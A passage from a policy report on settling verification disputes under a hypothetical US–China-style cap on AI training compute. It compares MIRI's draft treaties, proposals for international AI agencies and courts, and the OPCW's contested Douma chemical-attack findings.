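Baker and colleagues mention that states could presume a refusal to cooperate hides a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes agreements that rely on retaliation, in which other states may stop complying if one state fails to provide verification.

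A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), puts most of the burden on the state that wants to train. Its technical body may refuse permission for a run if that state doesn't give it enough access to the data. Larger runs that the treaty still allows need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Broken chips count as working until the technical body has certified their destruction. These defaults suit a treaty meant to stop most frontier training, but under an agreement that only caps training, they would let Belmark block runs that Arvia is entitled to carry out.

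For Arvia and Belmark, the best default is probably to treat Arvia's silence as a procedural breach and pause the disputed run once Arvia has used up its extensions. Arvia would lose time by stalling, but Belmark couldn't use a missed deadline as proof of cheating.

### From a question to a penalty

The escalating responses that Baker and colleagues list for ambiguous findings would work as follows:

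1. *Clarification.* The Verifier asks the Prover to explain, perhaps through a standing consultative commission.
2. *Focused investigation.* The Verifier checks the suspicious site or activity more intensively, for example by drawing more samples. The cost gives the Prover a reason to avoid careless errors.
3. *More intrusive checks.* The tests report more than a pass or a fail, and more people examine the Prover's records, starting with its own employees. In the end, the Verifier might read the code.
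4. *Precautionary pause.* The Prover switches off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.
5. *Partial penalty.* The other states impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, to deter a state from cheating through a series of ambiguous incidents.

After the focused investigation, technical staff should hand the case to a policy organ, the council of states that decides what a finding means. Until then, they need only powers the agreement can define in advance, such as asking questions, repeating computations and drawing more samples. More intrusive checks expose secrets, and technical expertise can't determine how much secrecy Arvia should give up to reassure Belmark.

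A real violation might continue while the policy organ debates, so the technical staff might need the power to pause one training run for a few days. At the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, pausing 50,000 H100s for a week would waste about $17 million of computing and delay the run.

Partial penalties could be very unfair if the states imposed them for every unexplained alarm. If Arvia received one-eleventh of the full penalty for each alarm, to match the chance that the alarm was real, it would receive the full penalty if it cheated and had 11 alarms. But it would still receive ten-elevenths of the penalty if it was honest and had ten false alarms. The states should therefore consider partial penalties only after repeat checks have removed most of the false alarms.

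### How much proof is enough?

The more harm a response would do if the accused state were honest, the more proof it should require. Let *C* be the harm from acting against an honest state, *H* the harm from failing to act against a cheat, and *p* the probability of a breach. Acting is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). A request for clarification does so little harm that a 1% chance of a breach might justify it. If missing a violation would do ten times as much harm as a needless pause, the threshold for a pause is one in 11. A single alarm in the first example just reaches that threshold. If a wrongful penalty would do nine times as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold for a penalty is 90%.

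Baker and colleagues note that verification would presumably end in a probability, such as a 90% chance that a state is complying. Technical staff should hesitate to report such a number, because it depends on *V*, their guess about how often that state cheats. They could instead report how many times they repeated the computation, on whose hardware and with what software, and which causes they have ruled out. The policy organ would then have to defend its own assumptions about Arvia's honesty.

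The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar imbalance of evidence in *Corfu Channel* (1949). Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers in 1946, and Britain could not investigate freely on Albanian territory. The Court let Britain rely more heavily on indirect evidence, provided that this evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. But it also held that Albania's control of its territory didn't by itself shift the burden of proof. By the same reasoning, Belmark could draw inferences from Arvia's withholding of records, but Arvia wouldn't have to prove its innocence merely because it owns the data centre.

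### Faults on purpose

Belmark's machine can leak one bit of information with each deliberate fault, but the investigation that follows may matter more. If enough false mismatches led to more intrusive checks, the tests might report kilobytes instead of a single bit. Baker and colleagues warn that this could be enough to leak algorithms. Since a dispute game shows which machine was wrong, the states could count each error against that machine's owner and, after too many errors, require the owner to replace the machine before another investigation starts.

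Arvia could pass off violations as faults. If false alarms average ten a year and occur independently, an honest state will exceed a limit of 16 alarms in only about 3% of years. But if Arvia cheated three times in a year and the checks caught every violation, its total would still be within that limit about 86% of the time. The states would therefore have to investigate individual alarms as well as count them.

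Arvia could also blame almost any gap in its records on a hardware failure, because real failures would be frequent. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, which comes to 24 a day in Arvia's cluster and more than 2,200 over the run. If the agreement required Arvia to keep every failed part until both sides had examined it, they could at least test the claim. But an intermittent fault might not reappear in the laboratory, so a part that passed every test would not prove that Arvia had lied.

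## What would an international AI agency be allowed to decide?

When no test can explain a gap in Arvia's records, somebody has to decide how to respond. The main proposals for an international AI agency leave such decisions to a council of states or to the agency's own staff. None of these agencies has been created, so the wording of the proposals is the best guide to who would collect the evidence, who would rule on it and by what vote, and whether the accused state could appeal.

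### Two drafts from one institute

The most detailed texts come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers reworked that draft as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) and a conference version published in July 2026 keep its structure.

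Both texts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Arvia's run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 80 times that limit, and the cap it agreed with Belmark is 100 times that limit. But their procedures for inspections and disputes don't depend on where the limit is, so Arvia and Belmark could copy them.

The book's draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Article III would give it a Technical Secretariat, a conference of all member states and an Executive Council with 15 seats. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold a seat, and elected states would hold the other ten for two-year terms. Each council member would have one vote and no veto. A majority could order a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Appointing or dismissing the Director-General, who runs the Secretariat, would take a two-thirds vote.

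MIRI's agreement starts instead with a council of two, the United States and China. The council can act only if both agree, and either can veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, which replaces the Secretariat. The conference version argues that this reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", since no agreement would work without those two countries, and that a small council can change the rules faster. The council could admit other members later.

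| Power | Treaty published with the book | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Agency inspectors, helped by states' intelligence services and whistleblowers | The states themselves, above all the two powers; the technical body coordinates |
| Rerun a declared computation | Agency, at its own facility | Technical body coordinates |
| Settle a disputed rerun | **No rule** | **No rule** |
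| Order chips off if checks can't give enough assurance | Agency | Technical body, unless either power vetoes it |
| Change technical limits for 30 days | Director-General | Director-General |
| Order a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Both powers together |
| Declare a breach | Majority of the council | Both powers together |
| Hear an appeal against a finding of breach | **No rule** | **No rule** |

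The Director-General may use the 30-day power to change the compute limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research, but only where waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, which requires a majority under the book's treaty and the consent of both powers under MIRI's agreement. Even without approval, a change could apply for almost a third of Arvia's 93-day run.

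### Whom a veto protects

A council of two will often deadlock, so it matters a lot what happens by default when the members disagree. Suppose the members were Arvia and Belmark, and inspections needed approval from both. If Belmark suspected Arvia of running a secret cluster, Arvia could block the inspection for as long as it wanted.

By contrast, large new training runs cannot go ahead unless both powers' inspectors approve them in writing. Requiring agreement would therefore shield a cheat from inspection and let a rival stop honest training.

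MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. It could plausibly be neutral when the two powers are judging a third country, but not in a dispute between them, because it would consist of the accuser and the accused.

Both drafts allow a state to act without waiting for a ruling. A state with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence may take "protective actions", which range up to sabotage and military strikes. It should try sanctions and other means first if there is time. Under both drafts, unauthorised training above the limits is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, so a state could use a disputed FLOP count to justify a military strike.

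An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. MIRI's researchers hope these short deadlines will persuade states to wait for the council. The council also reviews any protective action afterwards, but under MIRI's agreement, a power that bombed a data centre without good reason could block the finding against itself.

### Fifteen votes on checkpoint 42

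Under the book's treaty, Arvia couldn't block a ruling. If Arvia's explanation of the mismatch at checkpoint 42 didn't satisfy Belmark, the council could ask the Secretariat for more documents, hold closed technical sessions and vote. If each side could count on five votes, including its own, Belmark would need three of the other five members to win. Those five might know little about AI but trade heavily with one of the rivals.

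The draft doesn't bar the accuser or the accused from voting if they have seats. It also leaves unclear how many votes are needed to declare a breach. A quorum is ten members, so six states could be enough if "majority" means a majority of those present.

A council can sensibly vote on whether a mismatch breaks the agreement, but not on whether a calculation is correct. Both drafts list reruns of declared work among the agency's methods, but neither has rules for what to do if the accused state disputes the result, such as whose chips to use, how many times to repeat the calculation or how large a difference to allow.

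Arvia and Belmark could fill this gap with a clause that binds the council to the outcome of a dispute game. Members would then vote only on what the outcome means. That would protect Arvia from a hostile majority that ignored a correct result, and it would protect Belmark from a majority friendly to Arvia.

Without such a clause, the outcome would probably depend on another rule. If the agency judges that its methods can't give enough assurance about some chips, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. A mismatch that stayed unexplained could therefore shut down Arvia's cluster, even if nobody proved a breach. The book's treaty assigns this judgement to the agency without naming an organ, so the Secretariat might make it alone. Under MIRI's agreement, either of the two powers could veto the shutdown order, but no other country could.

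The book's treaty lets a state appeal against the agency only over delay. The agency has 30 days to respond to a declared run, and the run is approved if it doesn't. But the agency can extend the period as often as it likes, and the state can then complain to the Director-General or the council. A state that thought a finding of breach was wrong could leave the treaty, but only after giving 12 months' notice. It would also have to give up or disable every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which for Arvia would mean losing all 50,000 chips.

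### Should the states inspect each other directly?

Between the two drafts, MIRI's researchers moved most inspections from the agency to the states. The researchers expect the United States and China to insist on their own analysis whatever an agency reports, and they want to interfere as little as possible with existing intelligence work. Harack and colleagues also rely on direct verification at their neutral data centre.

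Direct inspection suits Belmark, which wouldn't have to trust anyone else's report, but Arvia would have to admit inspectors from the country most likely to steal its model. An agency could instead send inspectors from other countries. In both drafts, the accused and the accuser must each approve the team for a challenge inspection. The agency can speed up approval by keeping lists of acceptable inspectors. The accused must let the team in within 24 hours. Neither draft has a rule for a state that rejects every inspector.

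The two texts also treat secrets differently. Under the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it determines that a run broke the rules, in which case it gives every member state enough information to judge for itself. A mistaken finding against Arvia could therefore reveal some of its secrets to every member state before anyone corrected the mistake.

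Under MIRI's agreement, the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. It may ask developers for checkpoints, including the finished model. Taken literally, these two rules would give each power the other's models. An article on testing forbids access to a model without its owner's permission, but the draft leaves unclear which rule prevails. The new models at stake would be far from the frontier under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but could include the best in the world under a cap of 10²⁶.

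Arvia and Belmark may not need to choose between direct inspection and an agency to check the arithmetic, because two rival machines and a dispute game can settle disagreements about it. The choice matters more for work that outsiders can't repeat, such as watching the cables or reading a secret program. Agency staff from third countries could do that work with less risk to Arvia, provided Belmark believed them.

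### An agency that certifies countries

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would promote AI as well as control it. The agency would develop safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share in the benefits. It could start by comparing companies' promises with independent testers' findings, and by monitoring data centres remotely with cryptographic methods. Its auditors might later visit data centres, for example to check whether anyone had tampered with the chips' security features.

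The agency's strongest power would come from a companion treaty on chips, under which only countries whose regulation it had certified could import the most advanced ones. Refusing a certificate would itself penalize a country that depends on imports, but it would hardly affect one that makes its own chips. If Arvia made its own chips and Belmark imported them, only Belmark would face a penalty, which would make it harder for both to accept the agency as a referee.

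Belfield contrasts his plan with an International AI Organisation that Robert Trager and others proposed in 2023. That organisation's staff would mainly certify whole jurisdictions, whereas staff under Belfield's plan would monitor particular companies and clusters. Belfield sees this as a difference of degree, but it matters for disputes. If an agency certified only Arvia's regulator, the regulator would investigate checkpoint 42 itself, and Belmark would be unlikely to accept the regulator's verdict.

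Belfield also answers critics of the comparison with nuclear oversight, who object that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is and that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. He replies that tests of new models will produce evidence about the danger, and that large training runs need enormous, expensive data centres. The second reply is a convincing argument that data centres can be found, but a much weaker one that anyone could establish what the chips inside are computing, which a referee would have to do.

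### Bodies that already exist or could soon

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in annual reports. The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss policy. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect a data centre or rule on a state's conduct.

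The panel could still help with general groundwork, such as reviewing the evidence on how often chips make errors even when their operators are honest. But the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, so American officials might not accept even that work.

In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials presented as a way to coordinate rules, encourage joint innovation and help developing countries use AI. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang suggests a more powerful version than China proposed, with binding safety standards, compliance monitoring and a procedure for resolving disputes. Because states with different interests often deadlock, Huang would begin with a general convention and add duties through later protocols. Huang also suggests that a separate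 facility for evaluating frontier models could have its own voting rules.

Huang would limit the organisation to civil AI and leave military uses to other treaties. That limit, which the UN bodies share, would be a serious weakness in a referee. The same training run can produce a model for both hospitals and air forces, so Arvia could escape scrutiny by calling the run military. The United States might also doubt the neutrality of an organisation that China founded.

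Belfield would build his agency on cooperation among national AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. By his account, ten countries, including the United States and Britain, agreed with the European Union to form a network of these institutes, but China did not. The institutes share information and methods and can test models together, but they have no authority over one another's governments. Their engineers could help write a test procedure, but the network would be poorly placed to referee a dispute between the United States and China because its members are the United States and countries friendly to it.

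### Judges instead of inspectors

The International Court of Justice settles legal disputes between states, and its judgments are final. It can also appoint experts to establish facts. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court sent naval officers from neutral countries to Albania to test whether lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. Computer scientists could do similar work on a disputed training run, if Arvia let them in.

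But the Court can hear a case only if both states have consented. The United States ended its general consent in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never given general consent. Either could still accept the Court's authority for a single treaty. MIRI's researchers based their dispute procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows states to take a dispute to the Court by mutual agreement, but neither draft includes that option.

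The Court can move quickly in an emergency. In March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, and the judges issued an order the next day. Arizona still executed him that day. In 2001 the Court confirmed that such orders are binding, but it has no means of enforcing them. A state can ask the Security Council to enforce a final judgment, but the United States and China can each veto the request.

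The Permanent Court of Arbitration is really an office in The Hague that helps states set up tribunals. The states choose the arbitrators and the procedure for each case and can keep the hearings confidential, which would appeal to Arvia. The office can also support commissions of inquiry, which establish facts and leave the states to decide how to respond.

Such a commission worked well in 1904, after Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea. The Russians thought they had seen Japanese torpedo boats. Five admirals, including one from each side, investigated under the convention that had created the Permanent Court of Arbitration. About four months after the attack, they reported that there had been no torpedo boats, and Russia paid compensation. But both governments wanted to avoid a war, and neither had to reveal its most valuable secrets to settle the disputed fact.

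A state can also refuse to take part in a case. China did so when the Philippines brought an arbitration against it over the South China Sea, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered. When the tribunal ruled largely in the Philippines' favour in 2016, China declared the award void.

Courts would probably be more useful for appeals than for the original finding. Arvia might ask judges whether the council had exceeded its powers or misread the agreement, and the judges could answer without redoing any calculations. In aviation, states can already appeal decisions by the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, to the International Court of Justice.

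The process is slow, though. In October 2017 Qatar complained to the aviation council that its neighbours had closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. The council rejected the neighbours' argument that it had no authority over the dispute, and the Court rejected their appeal in July 2020. A political settlement ended the dispute in January 2021, before the council had ruled on the complaint itself. The dispute had lasted more than three years, long enough for Arvia to complete a dozen 93-day training runs.

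### Where the United States and China stand

The AI dialogue and the incident channel date from September 2026, when the two governments also planned a further exchange by November. Their presidents reached the unwritten understanding on military AI in November, but in early December it was still unclear whether officials had held the planned exchange.

MIRI lays out steps that could lead to its agreement. The incident channel resembles part of an early step, in which senior AI and cybersecurity officials open secure lines of communication. At that stage, the two governments would also disclose what their most powerful systems can do and notify each other before major training runs. Later, they would negotiate verifiable limits and jointly test verification methods.

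An incident channel would help if an AI system ran out of control, but it gives a referee nothing to check because it creates no duty to declare a training run. The November understanding would be even harder to referee because it is unwritten, and each side can remember it differently. As a modest next step, the two countries' engineers could run the same small training job and play a dispute game over a deliberate error. Both sides would learn which rules they had forgotten to write without having to reveal a valuable model.

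### Why states might refuse any agency

A great power may well refuse to join an agency that can outvote it. The book's treaty gives the five permanent members of the UN Security Council seats but no veto. If they had a veto, however, the agency could do little about the states that train the largest models. Having someone other than the agency's council do the arithmetic would reduce this problem, because a state could then block a penalty but not the result. The powers could still block inspections.

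An international AI agency could also give a few people too much power. MIRI's agreement lets the two council members amend the main text by themselves, while other states may only make recommendations. The book's treaty instead allows a single member state to block an amendment. Under either draft, the agency would hold a register of every large AI cluster and could order chips to be switched off. Anyone who secretly controlled its Director-General would have considerable influence over a rival's economy.

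MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its plan could leak sensitive information, help authoritarian governments and give up America's technological lead. It argues that racing to superintelligence is worse, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. A government that shares this fear might accept an intrusive agency, but one that only wants to stop its rival from getting ahead would probably accept much less, and the agency would have to settle disputes with fewer powers.

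An agency might also be set up too late. Belfield warns that building such institutions may take years or decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it. If the compute used for frontier training kept doubling every six months, the largest runs would grow 128-fold in that time. The new agency would need far more computing power than its founders had planned for to rerun the same share of each run.

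## What happened when states rejected the findings of the chemical weapons inspectorate?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose structure MIRI's drafts partly copy, already does much of what an AI agency would have to do. Since 1997, its staff in The Hague have checked whether states obey the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, keeping or using such weapons, and its member states have decided how to respond. For years, Syria and its ally Russia rejected the inspectors' findings about Syria, and official documents record both sides' arguments in detail.

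### Who finds the facts and who decides

The OPCW's Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, employs the inspectors and chemists. An Executive Council of 41 states supervises it and considers suspected breaches. The Conference, in which all 193 member states have a vote, oversees both. No state has a veto. If members can't reach consensus on a matter of substance, a decision in the Council needs 28 votes, two-thirds of its full membership, and a decision in the Conference needs two-thirds of the votes cast for or against.

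Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. No state used this power in the Convention's first 25 years. Under both MIRI drafts, by contrast, an inspection can start only if the council agrees.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Settlement of Disputes* article, states that disagree must consult each other and choose a peaceful way to settle the dispute. The Council can offer to mediate and recommend a deadline, and the Conference can set up a body to help. An accused state does not have to accept a neutral party's ruling, since going to the International Court of Justice takes both states' consent. According to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a summary by India's treaty authority, the Conference can restrict a state's rights and must refer especially grave cases to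 the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Russia has a veto in the Security Council.

### Samples that several laboratories can test

The OPCW's handling of samples is the closest existing counterpart to a technical check that others can repeat. OPCW (2023), the report that blamed Syria for an attack on the town of Douma, describes the procedure. Inspectors seal each sample and document everyone who handles it, a record known as the chain of custody. At the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands, chemists check the seals, split the sample and pack the portions with controls, only some of which contain a known chemical. They send the portions to at least two designated laboratories, outside institutions that have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests. If a laboratory misses the chemical in a control that contains it, or finds it in one that doesn't, the OPCW knows that something went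 wrong.

Syria could have repeated the analysis too, because the terms it had agreed to for the investigations entitled it to a portion of every environmental sample. OPCW (2019) explained this in written replies to Syria and Russia.

The seal serves roughly the same purpose as Arvia's hashes, and the portions resemble the identical copies of data that go to both machines in the sealed room. But a seal protects a sample only from the moment somebody applies it, and each test uses up material, so nobody can rerun the test indefinitely. Two honest laboratories can also give different answers, because two pieces of the same rubble may contain different amounts of a chemical and laboratories with different methods may detect different compounds.

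### Who was allowed to assign blame

In 2014 the Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals in Syria's civil war, but it had no authority to say who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the OPCW and the UN to identify those responsible. The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard gas.

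The mechanism needed regular renewal. Russia vetoed an extension two days before the Khan Shaykhun finding came out, then vetoed two more in November 2017, and the mechanism closed. Other governments took the matter to the OPCW's Conference, where Russia had one vote like every other member. In June 2018 the Conference told the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed but the mechanism had not reported on.

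| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Extend the joint mechanism | 11 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend the joint mechanism | 11 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it for 30 days | 12 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW Conference | Let the Secretariat identify perpetrators in Syria | 82 | 24 | Passed |
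| 9 July 2020 | OPCW Executive Council | Give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities | 29 | 3 | Passed |
| 21 April 2021 | OPCW Conference | Suspend Syria's voting rights | 87 | 15 | Passed |

The Secretariat's new Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. In April 2020 it blamed the Syrian air force for attacks with sarin and chlorine on Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council then set Syria the 90-day deadline, with only one vote more than it needed, and Syria missed the deadline. After the team had also blamed the air force for a chlorine attack on Saraqib, the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the OPCW, a penalty it had never before imposed on any member.

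The majority avoided the veto by moving to the Conference, but lost Russia's consent. Russia maintained that the 2018 decision exceeded the Conference's legal powers. When the team asked Russia in 2022 for evidence about Douma, Russia replied that, for that reason, its treaty duty to cooperate did not apply.

### Douma and the 2019 report

On the evening of 7 April 2018, as government forces closed in on rebel-held Douma, near Damascus, people there reported a gas attack. Witnesses said 43 people had died, most of them in one apartment building. A yellow gas cylinder lay in a hole in the building's roof terrace, and another lay on a bed in an empty apartment nearby. Russian officers visited on 9 April, after the rebels agreed to surrender, and their command announced that it had found no sign of chemical weapons or of anyone affected by them.

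The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syrian military sites on 14 April, before any inspector had taken a sample at the scene. OPCW inspectors first reached one of the buildings a week later. By then the dead were buried, and Russian military police had been guarding the area.

The inspectors gathered 129 samples, some of them from witnesses, sent 44 for analysis, and interviewed 39 people. OPCW (2018) reported early on that the laboratories had found no nerve agents. The final OPCW *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019) concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon. The chemical was probably chlorine gas, possibly from the cylinders. The report assigned no blame because that was outside the mission's mandate, as DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) noted.

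Syria rejected the findings entirely and called the OPCW biased, according to The New Arab's *Assad regime rejects OPCW report on deadly chlorine attack in Syria's Douma*. Russia's representative, Nebenzia (2019), accepted in *Letter dated 20 May 2019 from the Permanent Representative* that the OPCW's experts were competent and that the cylinders might have contained chlorine, but he insisted that somebody had placed them by hand to stage an attack. Russia no longer based its position on a lack of chemical traces, as it had after its officers' visit, which suggests that the laboratory work had narrowed the dispute without ending it.

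### Russia's objections and the Secretariat's answers

Russia found one apparent weakness in the laboratory results. Two laboratories had analysed the same 33 environmental samples, but by Russia's count their findings of chlorinated compounds matched in only one sample. The Secretariat replied that it considered each laboratory's findings factual, which didn't explain the difference. The laboratories' methods or detection limits may have differed, but the OPCW could have answered Russia better by publishing what each laboratory had looked for and the smallest amount it could detect.

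Most of the other objections concerned the choice of laboratories and the custody of samples. Russia asked why the OPCW had used only two of its 20 designated laboratories. Russia also gave little weight to 11 of the 44 analysed samples, because they came from alleged witnesses and the OPCW didn't say how they had been obtained. The Secretariat said that the mission didn't choose the laboratories and that their identities were confidential. It had kept custody of the witnesses' samples from the moment it received them, and it took the earlier gap in custody into account when weighing them.

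Russia complained that the OPCW had split the Douma samples in the Netherlands instead of in Syria and handed over Syria's portions only six months later. The agreed terms set no time or place for this, and a Syrian representative watched all 81 samples being split. Arvia and Belmark could avoid the same argument by fixing the time and place in advance.

The two sides also disagreed about witnesses. Russia had brought people from Douma to The Hague to deny the attack, and it accused the mission of giving them too little attention. To protect witnesses, the Secretariat would not say whom it had interviewed, so outsiders could not check whether it had chosen them fairly. The critical *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* objected that the report merged all the testimony into one account. It also claimed that the mission had considered no competing explanation,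 but there was at least one. The mission had considered whether an explosive shell made the hole in the roof terrace, and judged this unlikely because it found no typical shell fragments.

Another dispute concerned the mission experts' calculation of how fast a cylinder must have fallen to cause the damage. The report's charts, as Russia read them, showed impact speeds of 30 to 60 metres per second, which correspond to drops of 45 to 180 metres. Russia argued that Syrian helicopters never flew below 2,000 metres over towns, and that a cylinder dropped from that height would have hit at about 200 metres per second and done far more damage.

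Anyone can check Russia's speed figure. Without air, an object that falls a height *h* reaches a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. For 2,000 metres, this gives 198 metres per second, so Russia's figure ignores air resistance. A real cylinder would hit more slowly, especially if it fell sideways. But Russia fairly complained that the report gave neither the full calculations nor the experts' names. The mission said it had worked backwards from the damage and had assumed nothing about an aircraft or its height.

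### The inspectors who disagreed

In May 2019 an engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW staff member, appeared online. Al-bab's *OPCW chief speaks about the Douma leaked document* (2019) explains that Henderson thought the cylinders had probably been "manually placed", which contradicted the official report. In its first public reply, quoted in al-bab's *Leaked document revives controversy over Syria chemical attacks* (2019), the OPCW said that the mission had weighed all the information. Director-General Fernando Arias later said that Henderson's assessment pointed towards who was responsible, which the mission had no mandate to address, and that he had sent it to the attribution team.

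Other leaks showed that a second inspector had complained in June 2018 about an edited draft of the interim report. He thought it overstated the evidence for chlorine gas, since the traces might have come from other sources, such as household bleach. Russia called a special UN meeting on the affair in January 2020 (Masterson, 2020, *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*), and Henderson spoke at it by video (al-bab, 2020).

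The next month, the Secretariat published the results of an inquiry, which found that both men had broken confidentiality rules. According to the inquiry, Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and had written his assessment without authorisation and with incomplete information. The second inspector had left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis. Arias said that the two "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

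These are reasons to give their views less weight, but the inquiry investigated leaks, so it could not show that Henderson's engineering was wrong. An inspectorate that expects dissent could publish the minority's calculations next to the majority's, with the same measurements and software. Arvia and Belmark would then see whether their experts disagreed about the arithmetic or the assumptions.

### How the OPCW attributed the attack

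In January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The team had reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples. It also consulted ten outside experts and specialists, including some who had never worked on the case.

The team's chemical evidence addressed the suggestion that somebody had staged the attack with bleach. Chlorine reacts with phenols, compounds found in materials such as wood, by attaching chlorine atoms one at a time. Bleach can attach up to three, but the team's chemist concluded that attaching a fourth takes chlorine gas in high concentration. Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol, the compound with four chlorine atoms, in samples from both buildings. It is also an impurity in certain pesticides, but the samples contained none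 of those pesticides' main ingredient.

This evidence is weaker for the building where people died. The sample containing tetrachlorophenol from that building was a piece of concrete that a third party collected on 8 April 2018, and a designated laboratory did not receive it until 24 July. The team reconstructed the chain of custody, but a skeptic could still question who had held the concrete. At the other building, the inspectors themselves collected the pillow cover and paint chips that contained the compound.

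Wood samples gave more support. When one laboratory exposed pieces of the wood to concentrated chlorine, the amount of trichlorophenol, which has three chlorine atoms, rose about fivefold in some samples and up to a hundredfold in others. A small rise meant that chlorine had already reacted with most of the phenols in the wood. The samples with small rises came from floor level and those with large rises from about two metres up, which fits a gas 2.5 times as dense as air. Somebody staging the scene with bleach would have had to reproduce this pattern without knowing which pieces of wood inspectors would take.

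The density of the gas also explained how chlorine from a cylinder on the roof could kill people on the lower floors. Russia had raised this good question, and the 2019 report had left it open. Two independent models showed the gas flowing down through the building. The team concluded that several victims were exposed to it as they climbed from their basement shelter, following the usual advice to seek higher ground.

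Almost 80,000 simulated trajectories gave minimum drop heights of 175 metres for the roof terrace and about 140 metres for the bedroom. The team thought a helicopter could have flown below 1,000 metres because it was dark, although its first report had suggested that flying at about 4,000 metres would reduce the risk by day. Flight observers recorded five helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase and five circling over Douma at the time of the attack. The team found nothing to suggest that anyone but the Syrian air force was flying them, but neither Syria nor Russia supplied flight data that might have confirmed this.

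*Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (2020) had demanded on Russia's behalf that investigators visit the scene and collect samples themselves, but Syria refused to let the attribution team in. Syria had also moved the cylinders into storage in 2018, and in July 2021 it told the OPCW that an attack on a military site had destroyed them. Investigators could no longer check Henderson's measurements or the mission's against the cylinders.

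After President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, witnesses could speak more freely. In January 2025 medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that Assad's security services had pressured them to deny the attack. Their accounts weaken Russia's complaint about neglected witnesses, though they don't show who dropped the cylinders. Arias visited Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors began visiting suspected weapons sites in March. This access is more useful for finding weapons that Assad's government hid than for retesting Douma, where much of the physical evidence no longer exists.

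### Which objections would a one-step check remove?

A one-step check would settle a dispute over whether an agreed calculation on agreed inputs gives the stated result. For AI training, it would be a stronger test than any chemical analysis, because Arvia's committed data doesn't decay and every correct machine gets the same bits. In the Douma case, however, such a check would cover little more than the mismatch between the two laboratories and whether the trajectory simulations were run correctly, and Russia did not rest its case on faulty chemistry.

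Its complaints about samples, laboratories and witnesses concerned how the OPCW had selected the evidence. The Syrian Arab Republic (2019) similarly complained to the Executive Council about flaws in the mission's working methods. A one-step check can't answer such objections, because a machine can process badly chosen inputs perfectly. Jointly generated random draws could answer some of them, since neither Arvia nor Belmark could then accuse a referee of picking only convenient segments. But the inspectors in Douma had no complete list of evidence to draw from, and Belmark would have the same problem with undeclared training runs, or with hashes that might come from the wrong machine.

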